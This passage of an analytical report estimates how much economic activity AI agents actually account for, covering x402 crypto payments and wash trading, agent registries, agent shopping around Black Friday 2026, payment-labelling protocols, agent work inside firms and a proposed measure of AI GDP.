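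Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Four closed groups moved another $779,489, none of which left the groups.

The internal tier is more open to dispute. A company that runs wallets for many customers fills them from one account, just as a wash trader would, so some of these payments may serve real customers. Ling and colleagues compare the internal payments to entries in a payment company's internal books, which nobody counts as sales. They also found that if every group linked only by shared funding were innocent, the fictitious and internal tiers would make up 72% of payments instead of 85%.

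Unattributed payments may not be real purchases either. A statistical model classed 88% of the payers in this tier as behaving like wash traders, but this is weak evidence. The model was trained on seven people's judgements of 500 wallets, and those judgements were based on behaviour that honest agents also show.

Ling and colleagues estimate independent demand at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious, and falls to $12.8 million without the internal tier. The lower figure is the unattributed money that went to services in Coinbase's directory of x402 sellers. Real demand could be lower still, because some of those sellers may have hidden links to their buyers, or much higher, because the figure excludes sellers outside the directory. Even the upper figure equals only about $26 million a year, less than 0.01% of BCG's estimate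 of stablecoin payments in 2025.

The directory also overstates supply. Its 25,163 listings on Base in June 2026 led to only 811 addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned a combined total of about $2,234.

The number of payers would have been more informative than the number of payments. The October and January payment totals below are the products of the other two columns.

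| Month | Paying wallets | Payments per wallet | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | About 4 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | About 12 million |

Payments through x402 rose sixteenfold from October to November, while the number of paying wallets fell by a third. Even the October peak in payers partly reflected speculation, because people were using the protocol to obtain a new crypto token called PING.

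### How much looks like an AI agent

Independent buyers can still be scripts, so Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money comes from AI agents. TRM Labs found 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, that known facilitators had posted since May 2025 on Base, Solana and Polygon, another low-fee blockchain. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half of the money, $25.6 million, remained.

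Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The looser test counts a payer as an AI agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. By this test, agents account for 7.5% of the screened money, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also requires that the payer kept up this pattern for months and either appeared in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. This lowers the agents' share to 0.6%, or about $154,000 over about 16 months. Hodge separately reports that agents move between $5,000 and $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the stricter test's result.

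Both tests assume that an AI agent tries different services and so pays different prices, while a script keeps paying the same one. Hodge warns that this may understate the total. Many of today's agents may do a single job and pay a single service, and the tests would class them as scripts.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a script pays varying amounts when it buys from a service with variable prices. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Hodge's filter for bulk flows would probably remove that wallet, but smaller wallets like it could pass the looser test.

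### $2.59 billion in one month

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted $2.59 billion in signed USDC payments on five networks in August 2026. Its total includes every such payment, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had posted it.

| Network | Payments | Value | Median payment | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 339,249 | $2.33 billion | $25.61 | Moving USDC between blockchains |
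| Polygon | 8.1 million | $136.5 million | $0.01 | A trading venue and a loop of one-cent payments |
| Ethereum | 57,632 | $87.3 million | $72.16 | Larger payments between many parties |
| Base | 9.7 million | $35.9 million | $0.006 | Tiny payments and some shop purchases |
| Optimism | 28,100 | $0.2 million | $0.001 | Tiny payments |

One contract on Arbitrum received 88% of all the money. It is a bridge, so the 34,577 payers who used it were moving their own USDC to another blockchain rather than buying anything. Without the bridge, the total falls to $317 million, which still includes payments to the trading venue on Polygon.

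Bitquery attributes payments of one cent or less to agents, and these make up 71% of all payments by number. That share depends heavily on the cutoff, because 5.7 million payments on Polygon were for exactly one cent. Those payments and the ones from one busy wallet on Base make up 83% of the payments attributed to agents. Bitquery's estimate of real agent commerce is the remainder, about 2.2 million payments a month among thousands of buyers and sellers.

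According to Bitquery, agents on Base and Polygon moved a combined $57,000 or so. That looks too low, since the 5.7 million one-cent payments alone come to $57,000, and the wallet on Base, at about 0.7 cents per payment, would add tens of thousands of dollars more.

Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, examined payments to the same Polygon address in January 2026. Thirty new wallets appeared on the same day and made 91.8% of the 2.1 million x402 payments on the network over the following two weeks. Each made about 3,800 payments a day, almost all for exactly one cent. x402scan links the address to AIsa, a platform on which AI agents pay to collect data from X and similar sites. Four Pillars couldn't tell whether the payments came from a large data-collection job or an attempt to inflate the payment count. The product page that Ling and colleagues cite for lnpay is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway",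 so AIsa may also run the biggest hub on Base.

Estimates differ most on Solana, which has no log entry for signed authorisations. Bitquery counted payments of a cent or less for which someone other than the payer covered the network fee. It found 869,392 on one day in August, with no seller receiving more than 5.4% of them, and concluded that Solana looked the most like a real market. Ling and colleagues counted only USDC transfers for which one of 15 known facilitators paid the fee. They found about 177,000 a day, of which 64.5% went to a single recipient. Bitquery acknowledges that its rule also counts spam, so much of the variety of sellers it found may have nothing to do with x402.

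### Why the totals disagree

| Source | Period | Networks | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | Signed payments from known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Same | Solana | Transfers whose fee a known facilitator paid | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Payments from known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
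| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | x402 payments after removing wash trading and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Five, without Solana | Every signed USDC payment | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Most of the gap between Bitquery's total and the others comes from which payments each source counts. The comparable figure from Ling and colleagues is the $772 million they found for all signed payments on Base, not their $44.1 million for x402.

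Ling and Hodge report similar totals, but they must differ in which facilitators or transfers they include. Ling counts 186 million payments worth $53.2 million across two networks. Hodge finds more payments but slightly less money, despite covering a longer period and an extra network.

Visa's figures come from Artemis, whose filter for wash trading keeps far more payments than Ling's tiers would. Artemis counts 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million, while Ling left less than a fifth as many unattributed on Base, worth a similar $12.8 million. Outsiders can't check why the counts differ, because Artemis keeps its rules secret to stop projects from evading them. According to Four Pillars, the filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, with a daily high of 90%. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later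 filtered total of $19 million, about 90% of which came from roughly 4,000 wallets.

Estimates of these payments can differ widely even for the same month. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 (on 7 March, according to CryptoRank) that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, a figure taken from the protocol's own website, x402.org. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* found about $3 million for the same 30 days in Allium's blockchain data, and $1.6 million after applying Artemis's filter. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, and so had little reason to understate the figure.

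The figure on x402.org may have been out of date. According to Particle News, the site still showed $24.24 million and 72.4 million transactions for the latest 30 days in June 2026. Ling and colleagues counted only 25.3 million payments on Base between January and late June. In their series, only November 2025 comes close to 72.4 million, so the site was probably still showing numbers from the boom at the end of that year.

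### Growth in the second half of 2026

In October 2026, Grigera Naón reported figures from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that Base had carried over 138 million x402 payments in total by the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 1,500 by the middle of 2025. Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, expected the trend to be exponential. However, a running total keeps rising even if payments slow down, and 78% of the payments in Ling's count took place in November and December 2025.

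A few wallets can also account for much of the recent growth. In June, crypto.news reported that Chainalysis had counted just over 100 million transactions, so the total has since risen by up to 38 million. The busy wallet in Bitquery's study made 13.2 million payments between mid-July and early September, which could make up a third of that rise.

Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work instead of one-off experiments. But an operator who funds many wallets, spends from them immediately and keeps topping them up would produce the same figures.

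The totals also leave out some networks. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports 8 million x402 payments in one month on that blockchain, which none of these studies covers. That is more than two-fifths of the number Bitquery found on its five networks in August.

### A registry of agents

Analysts would have to guess less if agents identified themselves as agents. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard in use since January 2026, lets an owner register an agent on a blockchain with a link to a file that describes it. Other accounts can then rate the agent. Registration is self-declared, like the tag on futures orders, but no exchange checks the entries or punishes false ones.

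*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agent registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. More than half of the registrations on Ethereum had no link to a description. Owners can register agents in bulk, and 446 transactions created 48% of Ethereum's registrations.

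The ratings are no more reliable. An agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, but anyone else can, even without having bought anything from it, and an owner can get around the ban by opening a new wallet. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses. A single rating, which cost $0.0027 on Base, was enough to push a typical agent's average score above 90 out of 100.

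Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first money came from a common source, so the groups may also include some unrelated people.

The registry has since grown to 1.68 million registrations as of late October 2026, according to ASPERN's live tracker, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, and 12% of them had a readable description. ASPERN had seen 39,843 addresses make an agent payment, but it could match only 584 of them (1.5%) to an agent it could name. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are buying. These figures also weaken Hodge's stricter test, which counts a place in the registry as evidence that a payer is an AI agent.

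### The statistic that is hardest to fake

An indicator of agent payments should be expensive to inflate. The number of payments is cheap to raise, and so is their total value, because a wash trader gets the money back. Repeat buying alone is also an unreliable indicator. Among payers in Ling's study who stayed active for more than a week, 94% of those in the fictitious tier were still active after four weeks, compared with 59% of those who paid advertised services. ASPERN found that 446 addresses that never stop paying make 87% of all the agent payments it tracks.

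The time of day helps a little more in identifying wash traders. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning no daily rhythm. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services, 0.12 for payers in the internal tier and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious tier. But the rhythm comes from people's sleep, so an AI agent that worked through the night on its own would look like a wash trader, and an early indicator most needs to catch such agents.

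The number of payers who keep buying from several unrelated sellers is the hardest figure to fake. An analyst might count wallets that paid at least $1 to each of three sellers in each of three consecutive months, excluding any that share a funder with the sellers or get any of the money back. Faking 10,000 such wallets would require paying at least $90,000 to unrelated sellers. By comparison, lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost the operator less than $7,000. A wash trader could set up the sellers too, but would have to fund every wallet through a separate route and never collect the money in one place.

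The number of payers who spread their payments across several recipients would start very low, so real growth should be easy to see. When Ling and colleagues compared the payers of the 40 largest hubs on Base, the typical pair of hubs had no payers in common. On Solana, 95% of payers sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient.

The measure would still miss both Hodge's single-purpose agents and the customers who pay through a platform's shared wallet, and it would include scripts that buy from several sellers. Sellers could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many paid requests they answered and for how many separate customers.

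## Purchases by AI agents on cards and in online shops

Households do most of their spending by card and bank transfer. The records belong to banks, card networks and payment processors, which publish only what they choose, so outsiders can't count agents' purchases the way they can on a blockchain. Company figures for AI's share of online sales in the week around Black Friday 2026 range from about 0.05%, for orders that AI agents placed, to 21%, for every sale that AI was expected to influence.

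### Automatic payments before AI agents

Direct debits, which make up about a tenth of British payments and slightly more of non-cash ones, are only part of the automation that came before AI agents. Many card payments also run on fixed instructions. A customer who signs up for a streaming service approves the first payment, and the service's software then charges the stored card every month. Hotels charge guests who fail to turn up in a similar way, and some toll operators charge a driver's card when the account balance runs low. Card networks have businesses mark these charges as merchant-initiated, much as futures exchanges have traders mark automated orders. Direct debit figures exclude these card charges and standing orders, so a tenth is a low estimate of the share of payments that fixed instructions already start.

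These older automated payments can make purchases by AI agents hard to detect. If an agent takes out a subscription, the charges from the second month onwards look the same as those for a subscription taken out by a person. The totals are also so large that a new source of machine-initiated payments barely changes them. The number of British direct debits alone grew by about 90 million between 2024 and 2025, probably far more than the number of purchases AI agents currently make in a year.

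### Four meanings of AI shopping

Reports on AI shopping tend to run together four different things, only one of which passes the approval test.

| Class | What happens | Machine-initiated? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-referred visit | A person clicks a link in an AI assistant's answer and arrives at a shop's site | No, and there may be no purchase |
| AI-influenced purchase | A person buys something after AI recommended it or answered a question about it | No |
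| Approved agent purchase | An AI agent fills in the order and a person confirms it | No |
| Unsupervised agent purchase | An AI agent orders and pays without a person confirming that purchase | Yes |

*Agentic BFCM* (2026), by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, distinguishes "agentic orders" from visits and influence. An agent completes these orders, from finding the product to paying for it. The definition combines purchases that a person approved with those an agent made unsupervised. The other counts of agents' orders from November also combine the two, so they are upper limits on the machine-initiated purchases among the orders they cover.

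### Visits and influence in November 2026

Adobe sells software that tracks visits and sales for online shops. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI-referred traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, was 91% higher than a year earlier and 1,373% higher than two years earlier. Adobe counted visits by people who clicked on a link from an AI service.

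Traffic growth slowed sharply in the latest year. Traffic was 1.9 times its 2025 level and 14.7 times its 2024 level, so it had grown about 7.7-fold between 2024 and 2025.

Sales from these visits probably grew faster than the visits did. An AI-referred visit brought in 103% more revenue than other visits, compared with 35% more the year before. If revenue per visit from other sources stayed the same, sales through AI links nearly tripled (1.91 × 2.03 ÷ 1.35 = 2.87). Some of the difference in revenue per visit may come from who clicks, though Adobe presents it as AI driving revenue for retailers. A person who has already compared vacuum cleaners in a chat window is closer to buying one than a person who taps an advert on social media.

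Salesforce, which runs software for online retailers, publishes a much broader figure. TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026) reports its forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide on 24–30 November 2026, or 21% of $357 billion. Salesforce expected AI-influenced sales to grow 13%, which implies about $67 billion in 2025. It put all online sales for that week in 2025 at $336.6 billion, so the AI-influenced share was about 20%.

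A rise of one percentage point is surprisingly small for a year in which AI-referred traffic grew 123%, by Salesforce's own measurement (International Business Times, *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm*, 2026). This is probably because most of the influence comes from product recommendations, which online shops were generating with machine learning long before shoppers could ask chatbots for suggestions. The 21% is therefore a poor indicator of how fast AI agents are spreading.

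Some of the activity behind such figures isn't shopping. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* also describes agents that changed delivery addresses and started returns. PayPal's AI agents resolved more than 24 million customer-service contacts in roughly the first ten months of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Advances AI Plans as BNPL Payment Volume Rises 25%* (2026). This work is done by software but belongs in none of the four classes.

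Surveys count people instead of purchases, and their percentages are higher still. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a retail trade group's finding that 59% of American consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. Someone who asked an AI one question about a toy and then bought twenty presents unaided would count toward that 59%. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

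### Orders that agents placed

The best figures for purchases come from Stripe, whose digital wallet, Link, lets AI assistants pay with a customer's money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same four days in 2025, so the agents' share was about 0.05% by value, or slightly less if Stripe's total has grown since then.

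FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that, by Stripe's figures, agents' purchases through Link rose to 115 times their level on 1 September, and to a rate of more than $1 billion a year. The figures include only cases in which a user told an agent to complete a purchase, not searches or comparisons.

Both accounts are right, because agents' spending started very low. If the 115-fold rise ended at about $1 billion a year, agents were spending around $24,000 a day through Link at the start of September. At the October average of $235 per purchase, that is about 100 purchases a day. The average was $248 over the four-day Black Friday weekend, so $20 million in spending would have been roughly 80,000 purchases.

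The holiday explains some of the growth but probably not most of it, as purchases had already reached about 80 times the September level by mid-November. On Black Friday, the value was 95% higher than on the previous Friday. FinWave Japan also reports that the number of users grew by 49% and the number of purchases by 71%, so the average user bought about 15% more often and spent about 14% more each time. People who shop without agents also spend more on Black Friday. Dividing agent purchases by all Link purchases on the same day would remove that effect, and the share in an ordinary week in February will be more informative than any figure from November.

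Repeat purchases are a better sign that people find the agents useful. Of those who bought through an agent once, 56% did so again, and of those who bought nine times, 78% bought a tenth time. The 78% figure describes enthusiasts, since people who disliked the experience had dropped out by then.

Forter counts orders at the shops it protects, whichever wallet the agent uses. In the five days from Thanksgiving, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Over the 90 days to 29 November, their orders rose 16-fold. Stripe's series covers almost the same three months but grew seven times as much as Forter's. Stripe measured spending through a single wallet that hardly any agents had used in September, while Forter counted orders across a network where agents were already buying. As with HUMAN Security's figures for agent traffic, both multiples are hard to interpret without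 knowing the agents' starting share.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, or 0.016%. In Forter's data, agents' orders average $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. If the same ratio applied to Manic's orders, agents' share of the value would be about 0.036%, close to Stripe's 0.05%. The two estimates may draw on some of the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

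| Source | Figure | Class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | AI traffic up 91% in a year | AI-referred visits | Growth only |
| TMTPost, forecast by Salesforce | $75.8 billion | AI-influenced purchases | 21% of online sales worldwide |
| International Business Times | Purchases by autonomous agents | Unsupervised, possibly with some approved | Under 1% of transactions |
| Landymore, from Stripe | $20 million | Agent purchases, approved and unsupervised | About 0.05% of Stripe's payments by value |
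| Manic | One order in 6,150 | Agent purchases, approved and unsupervised | 0.016% of orders |

### Choosing the total to divide by

Private estimates of total online sales aren't interchangeable. Salesforce forecast $84 billion in American sales for "Cyber Week", while Adobe measured $48.6 billion. Most of the gap arises because Salesforce's week has seven days and Adobe's has five. Their figures for Cyber Monday alone are much closer. *Cyber Monday on track to set online spending record* (D'Innocenzio and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports a Salesforce projection of $14.6 billion, and Adobe's final figure was $15.6 billion. Dividing agents' purchases for five days by Salesforce's seven-day total would understate their share by about two-fifths.

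Official statistics avoid the problem of rival definitions but are published later. The US Census Bureau estimated US online retail sales at about $1.2 trillion in 2024. Its definition excludes travel agencies and ticket sellers, which matters because AI agents buy a lot of travel. Flights, trips and hotels made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in early and mid-November. In the week to 30 November, retail made up 51% of that spending.

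At a rate of $1 billion a year, about $500 million of agents' spending through Link would be retail, or 0.04% of the Census Bureau's total. This estimate compares a holiday peak with an annual figure from two years earlier. It also covers only Link, so it leaves out an unknown amount spent by agents that pay with a card number saved in a browser or through another company's wallet.

The $75.8 billion in AI-influenced sales equals about 6% of a year's online retail sales in the United States, but the comparison means little because Salesforce's figure is worldwide. Calculating their share would require a worldwide sales total for the same week, which no statistical agency publishes.

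### What a payment label can record

A card payment reaches the customer's bank as a message with fields for the card, the amount, the shop and the type of payment. Card networks could add a label for payments by AI agents, as they did for merchant-initiated charges. Since 2025, payment and AI companies have introduced several methods of identifying agents, which put the label in different places.

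| Scheme | What it records | Who can read it | Whether a person approved the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature on the agent's requests to a shop's website, showing which agent it is and whether it is browsing or paying | The shop and the companies that run its site | Not by itself |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A token, or substitute card number, tied to a registered agent and the customer's consent | Mastercard, the customer's bank and others handling the payment | Only if the record of consent is specific enough |
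| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed statements of what the customer authorised, called mandates | The shop, the payment network and the bank, each for its own part | Yes |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | An order sent straight to the shop's checkout, with a payment token limited to that shop and amount | The shop, its payment processor and the agent's operator | Depends on how the agent's operator uses it |

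AP2 comes closest to recording the data needed to count machine-initiated transactions. Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets. If the customer is present, the agent finds the tickets, then the seller and the customer both sign the basket, creating a cart mandate. If the tickets aren't on sale yet, the customer can instead sign an intent mandate with conditions such as "two seats, no more than $200 each, as soon as sales open", and the agent buys them later. In Google's design at launch in September 2025, the network and the bank then receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

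Counting settled payments whose mandate marks the customer as absent would closely approximate the machine-initiated share, but an analyst would still have to judge close cases. If a customer signs an instruction to buy a particular lamp from a particular shop when its price drops below $80, the agent decides little except the timing, so the purchase sits near a trading algorithm's trades on the scale of initiation. An agent told to "find me a nice lamp" decides nearly everything. Both mandates would mark the customer as absent, so the analyst would have to use their wording to tell them apart.

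ACP records less about approval. When OpenAI launched it for purchases inside ChatGPT, the user had to confirm the order before the shop received it. These purchases count as human under the approval test, even though the shop's records show an order from an AI agent. A retailer that reported all its ACP orders as autonomous purchases would misclassify most or all of them.

Visa's signed requests identify the agent to the shop, but the customer's bank might never see the signature. Mastercard's token travels with the payment, so the bank can read it, but the shop's web team might not see it. Matching the two would require a record that links the visit to the payment, and a statistical agency would need access to both.

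Companies have announced partnerships more readily than they have published volumes. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports Mastercard's chief executive as saying that the company's partnership with OpenAI includes the use of Agent Pay. Such a deal gives agents another way to pay, and may raise the number of labelled purchases by moving existing ones onto a labelled route. The monthly number of payment tokens used, as a share of all online card payments, would be much more useful, and Mastercard should be able to produce it.

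### Agents at the ordinary checkout

An agent can make a purchase without any of these schemes. It can open a shop's website in a browser, add a coat to the basket, type in the address and card number, and press "pay". The bank receives what looks like a normal online card payment by the customer. The payment message doesn't record that an agent chose the coat, what the customer had asked for, or whether the customer looked at the basket first.

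Most agent purchases now seem to go through shops' own pages. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders did so in the week of 23 November, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. The other 20% in the November week went through a commerce protocol, either ACP or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, in which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout.

Because of that reversal, an index that counted only protocol orders would have missed most of the growth in agents' orders. Agents' orders grew about 16-fold over roughly the same period. If 85% of them used a protocol at the start and 20% at the end, protocol orders grew less than fourfold (16 × 20 ÷ 85 = 3.8), while orders through ordinary pages grew about 85-fold.

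Much of the change comes from one product, Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta introduced in September 2026 and that uses shops' ordinary pages. In the last week of November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT placed 18%. If Meta changed Muse to ask for confirmation before every order, the unsupervised share could fall steeply overnight even if people bought the same things.

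Counting these orders depends on recognising the agents, and a detection system may not recognise a new one at first. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September. Any agent it hadn't yet identified would have been counted as a human shopper, so part of the measured growth could come from better detection.

Shops often can't tell whether an AI agent made a purchase. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026) reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify both AI-driven traffic and AI-driven purchases, though some of the others may be able to identify one of the two. A survey that asked retailers what share of their sales came from agents would still mostly collect guesses. Wallets and processors are better placed to measure this, because a wallet that gives an agent permission to spend can identify the agent's purchase even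 when the shop can't.

Some shops also block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its site in September over security and privacy concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta's Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026). A block by such a large retailer reduces the number of agent purchases for reasons unrelated to what agents can do or what customers want, and lifting it could cause a sudden jump. Blocks also give developers a reason not to identify their agents, which would make the share of purchases labelled as made by agents less reliable as more purchases came to depend on them.

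### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of agents' purchases use definitions at least as loose as those behind the November figures. In October 2025, McKinsey forecast that agentic commerce could account for up to $1 trillion of "orchestrated" retail revenue in the United States by 2030, and $3–5 trillion worldwide. "Orchestrated" can include purchases that a person approves, and perhaps some that an agent only steers. That same autumn, Morgan Stanley forecast that "agentic shoppers" would account for $190–385 billion of American online spending, or 10–20% of the market.

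Agents' purchases through Link would have to double about every six months to grow from $1 billion a year to $190 billion by the end of 2030. Agents' orders on Forter's network grew faster than that in the autumn of 2026, doubling four times in three months, but few products keep up their early growth for years. Forecasts can also miss over much shorter periods. In November 2025, Salesforce predicted only days ahead that AI agents would influence $73 billion of sales in one week, but its later growth figures imply about $67 billion.

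Whether Morgan Stanley's forecast comes true may depend mostly on which sales count. Salesforce's estimate of 21% for AI-influenced sales is already above the forecast range, but if only orders placed by an agent count, Stripe's figures for November 2026 would have to be about 200 times higher to reach the bottom of the range.

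## Work done by AI inside firms

Payment records cover transactions between separate parties. When an AI agent writes a program or checks an insurance claim for the company that runs it, nobody pays for the task itself, and the only resulting payment may be a monthly bill for computing. Such internal work is probably the largest gap in payment data, because colleagues do most office work for each other without charging.

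### Half the work for 2% more in payments

Suppose a company earns $300,000 a month selling booking software to hotels. It employs 20 programmers at $10,000 a month each and makes 30 payments a month to other suppliers. It then starts using AI agents, at $5,000 a month, to do half of the programmers' tasks. The company might keep all 20 programmers, who would use the spare time to check the agents' work and plan new features, or it might let ten of them go.

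| Each month | Before | Agents do half, everyone stays | Agents do half, ten leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Other suppliers | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| AI bill | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total paid out | $250,000 | $255,000 | $155,000 |
| Number of payments | 50 | 51 | 41 |
| Wages as a share of value added | 80% | 81.6% | 40.8% |

If everyone stays, the company's payments rise by 2%. A manager may well approve the AI bill, and then the company still makes no machine-initiated payments. If ten programmers leave, payments fall by 38%, but the bank would see about the same drop if the ten had resigned and the company couldn't replace them.

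Real companies seem closer to the first case so far. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude, reported few layoffs but less hiring. A company's records don't show the salaries it would have paid to people it didn't hire.

The example also shows why spending on AI is a poor measure of the work AI does. The programmers charged $100,000 for the tasks that the agents now do for $5,000. If the price of AI halved, the same work would look half as large by this measure.

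### Hours worked by agents

Companies can also count the hours that agents work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That count covers only interactive sessions, in which an employee can step in. Agent hours first exceeded employee hours in March, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

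The ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour doesn't mean that agents did six-sevenths of the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If the six hours include this waiting, agents were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour (6 × 0.2). An active hour is also hard to compare with a person's hour, because an agent might write as much code in that time as a person writes in a week, or might spend it repeating a mistake.

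Engineers at Anthropic also made five times as many code commits (saved changes to a program) as they had six months earlier. Commits are an imprecise measure of output, because one can change a single line or a thousand, and agents may split the same work into more of them.

In the same study, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff under that pressure may approve work they haven't read. A log would still record a human approval each time, so the machine share measured by the approval test could stay flat while people stopped checking.

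Anthropic is far from a typical employer, because it develops the model and has reorganised its work around it. Its figures are more useful for showing what a heavily automated office might look like than for estimating how common such offices are.

### A separate GDP for AI

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the size of the American AI sector. They treat all data centres and AI laboratories as if they were on an island with its own economy, which imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it imports.

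Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They work out how many hours the chips ran from the power draw of each type of chip, then price those hours at the rates companies pay to rent such chips. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. Data on how AI companies divide their computing are scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes into research and training new models and half into answering users' requests. They count the first half as investment. They multiply the second half by 1.5 to allow for the AI companies' margin, then subtract imports.

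| Part of AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

New chips and buildings add nothing to the total, because the island imports them before it invests in them.

AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2024, from $41.9 billion to $102.5 billion, and by about the same percentage in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. The dollar value rose 2.4-fold in 2025, and the quality adjustment multiplied that increase by another 11.

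Most of the adjustment comes from the falling price of AI answers. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The price of a given amount of text from these models fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text. But models' answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2), a 94% fall in the price per answer. Spending on answers rose 2.42-fold in 2025, so the quality-adjusted quantity rose about 39-fold (2.42 × 16).

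Official statisticians would have estimated much lower growth in the quantity of AI answers. They rarely record quality-adjusted price falls of even 20–30% a year in fast-moving technologies. With a 30% fall, the same spending would imply growth of about 250%, instead of nearly 3,800%. In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey name better algorithms as the largest source of growth, ahead of new data centres and more efficient chips.

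The adjustment assumes that models with better test scores are worth correspondingly more. But if a company uses AI to sort invoices and last year's model already sorted them correctly, a better one adds little. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this uncertainty. They calculate that if all the improvement had passed into the economy's final output, it would have added two percentage points to real US GDP in 2024 and four in 2025, but they treat this as an upper bound and don't think AI is distorting the headline figures much yet.

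The quality-adjusted series can't measure AI's share of the economy. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produced, but that doesn't mean AI did all the work. The unadjusted figure of $251 billion, a little under 1% of US GDP, is a more sensible numerator.

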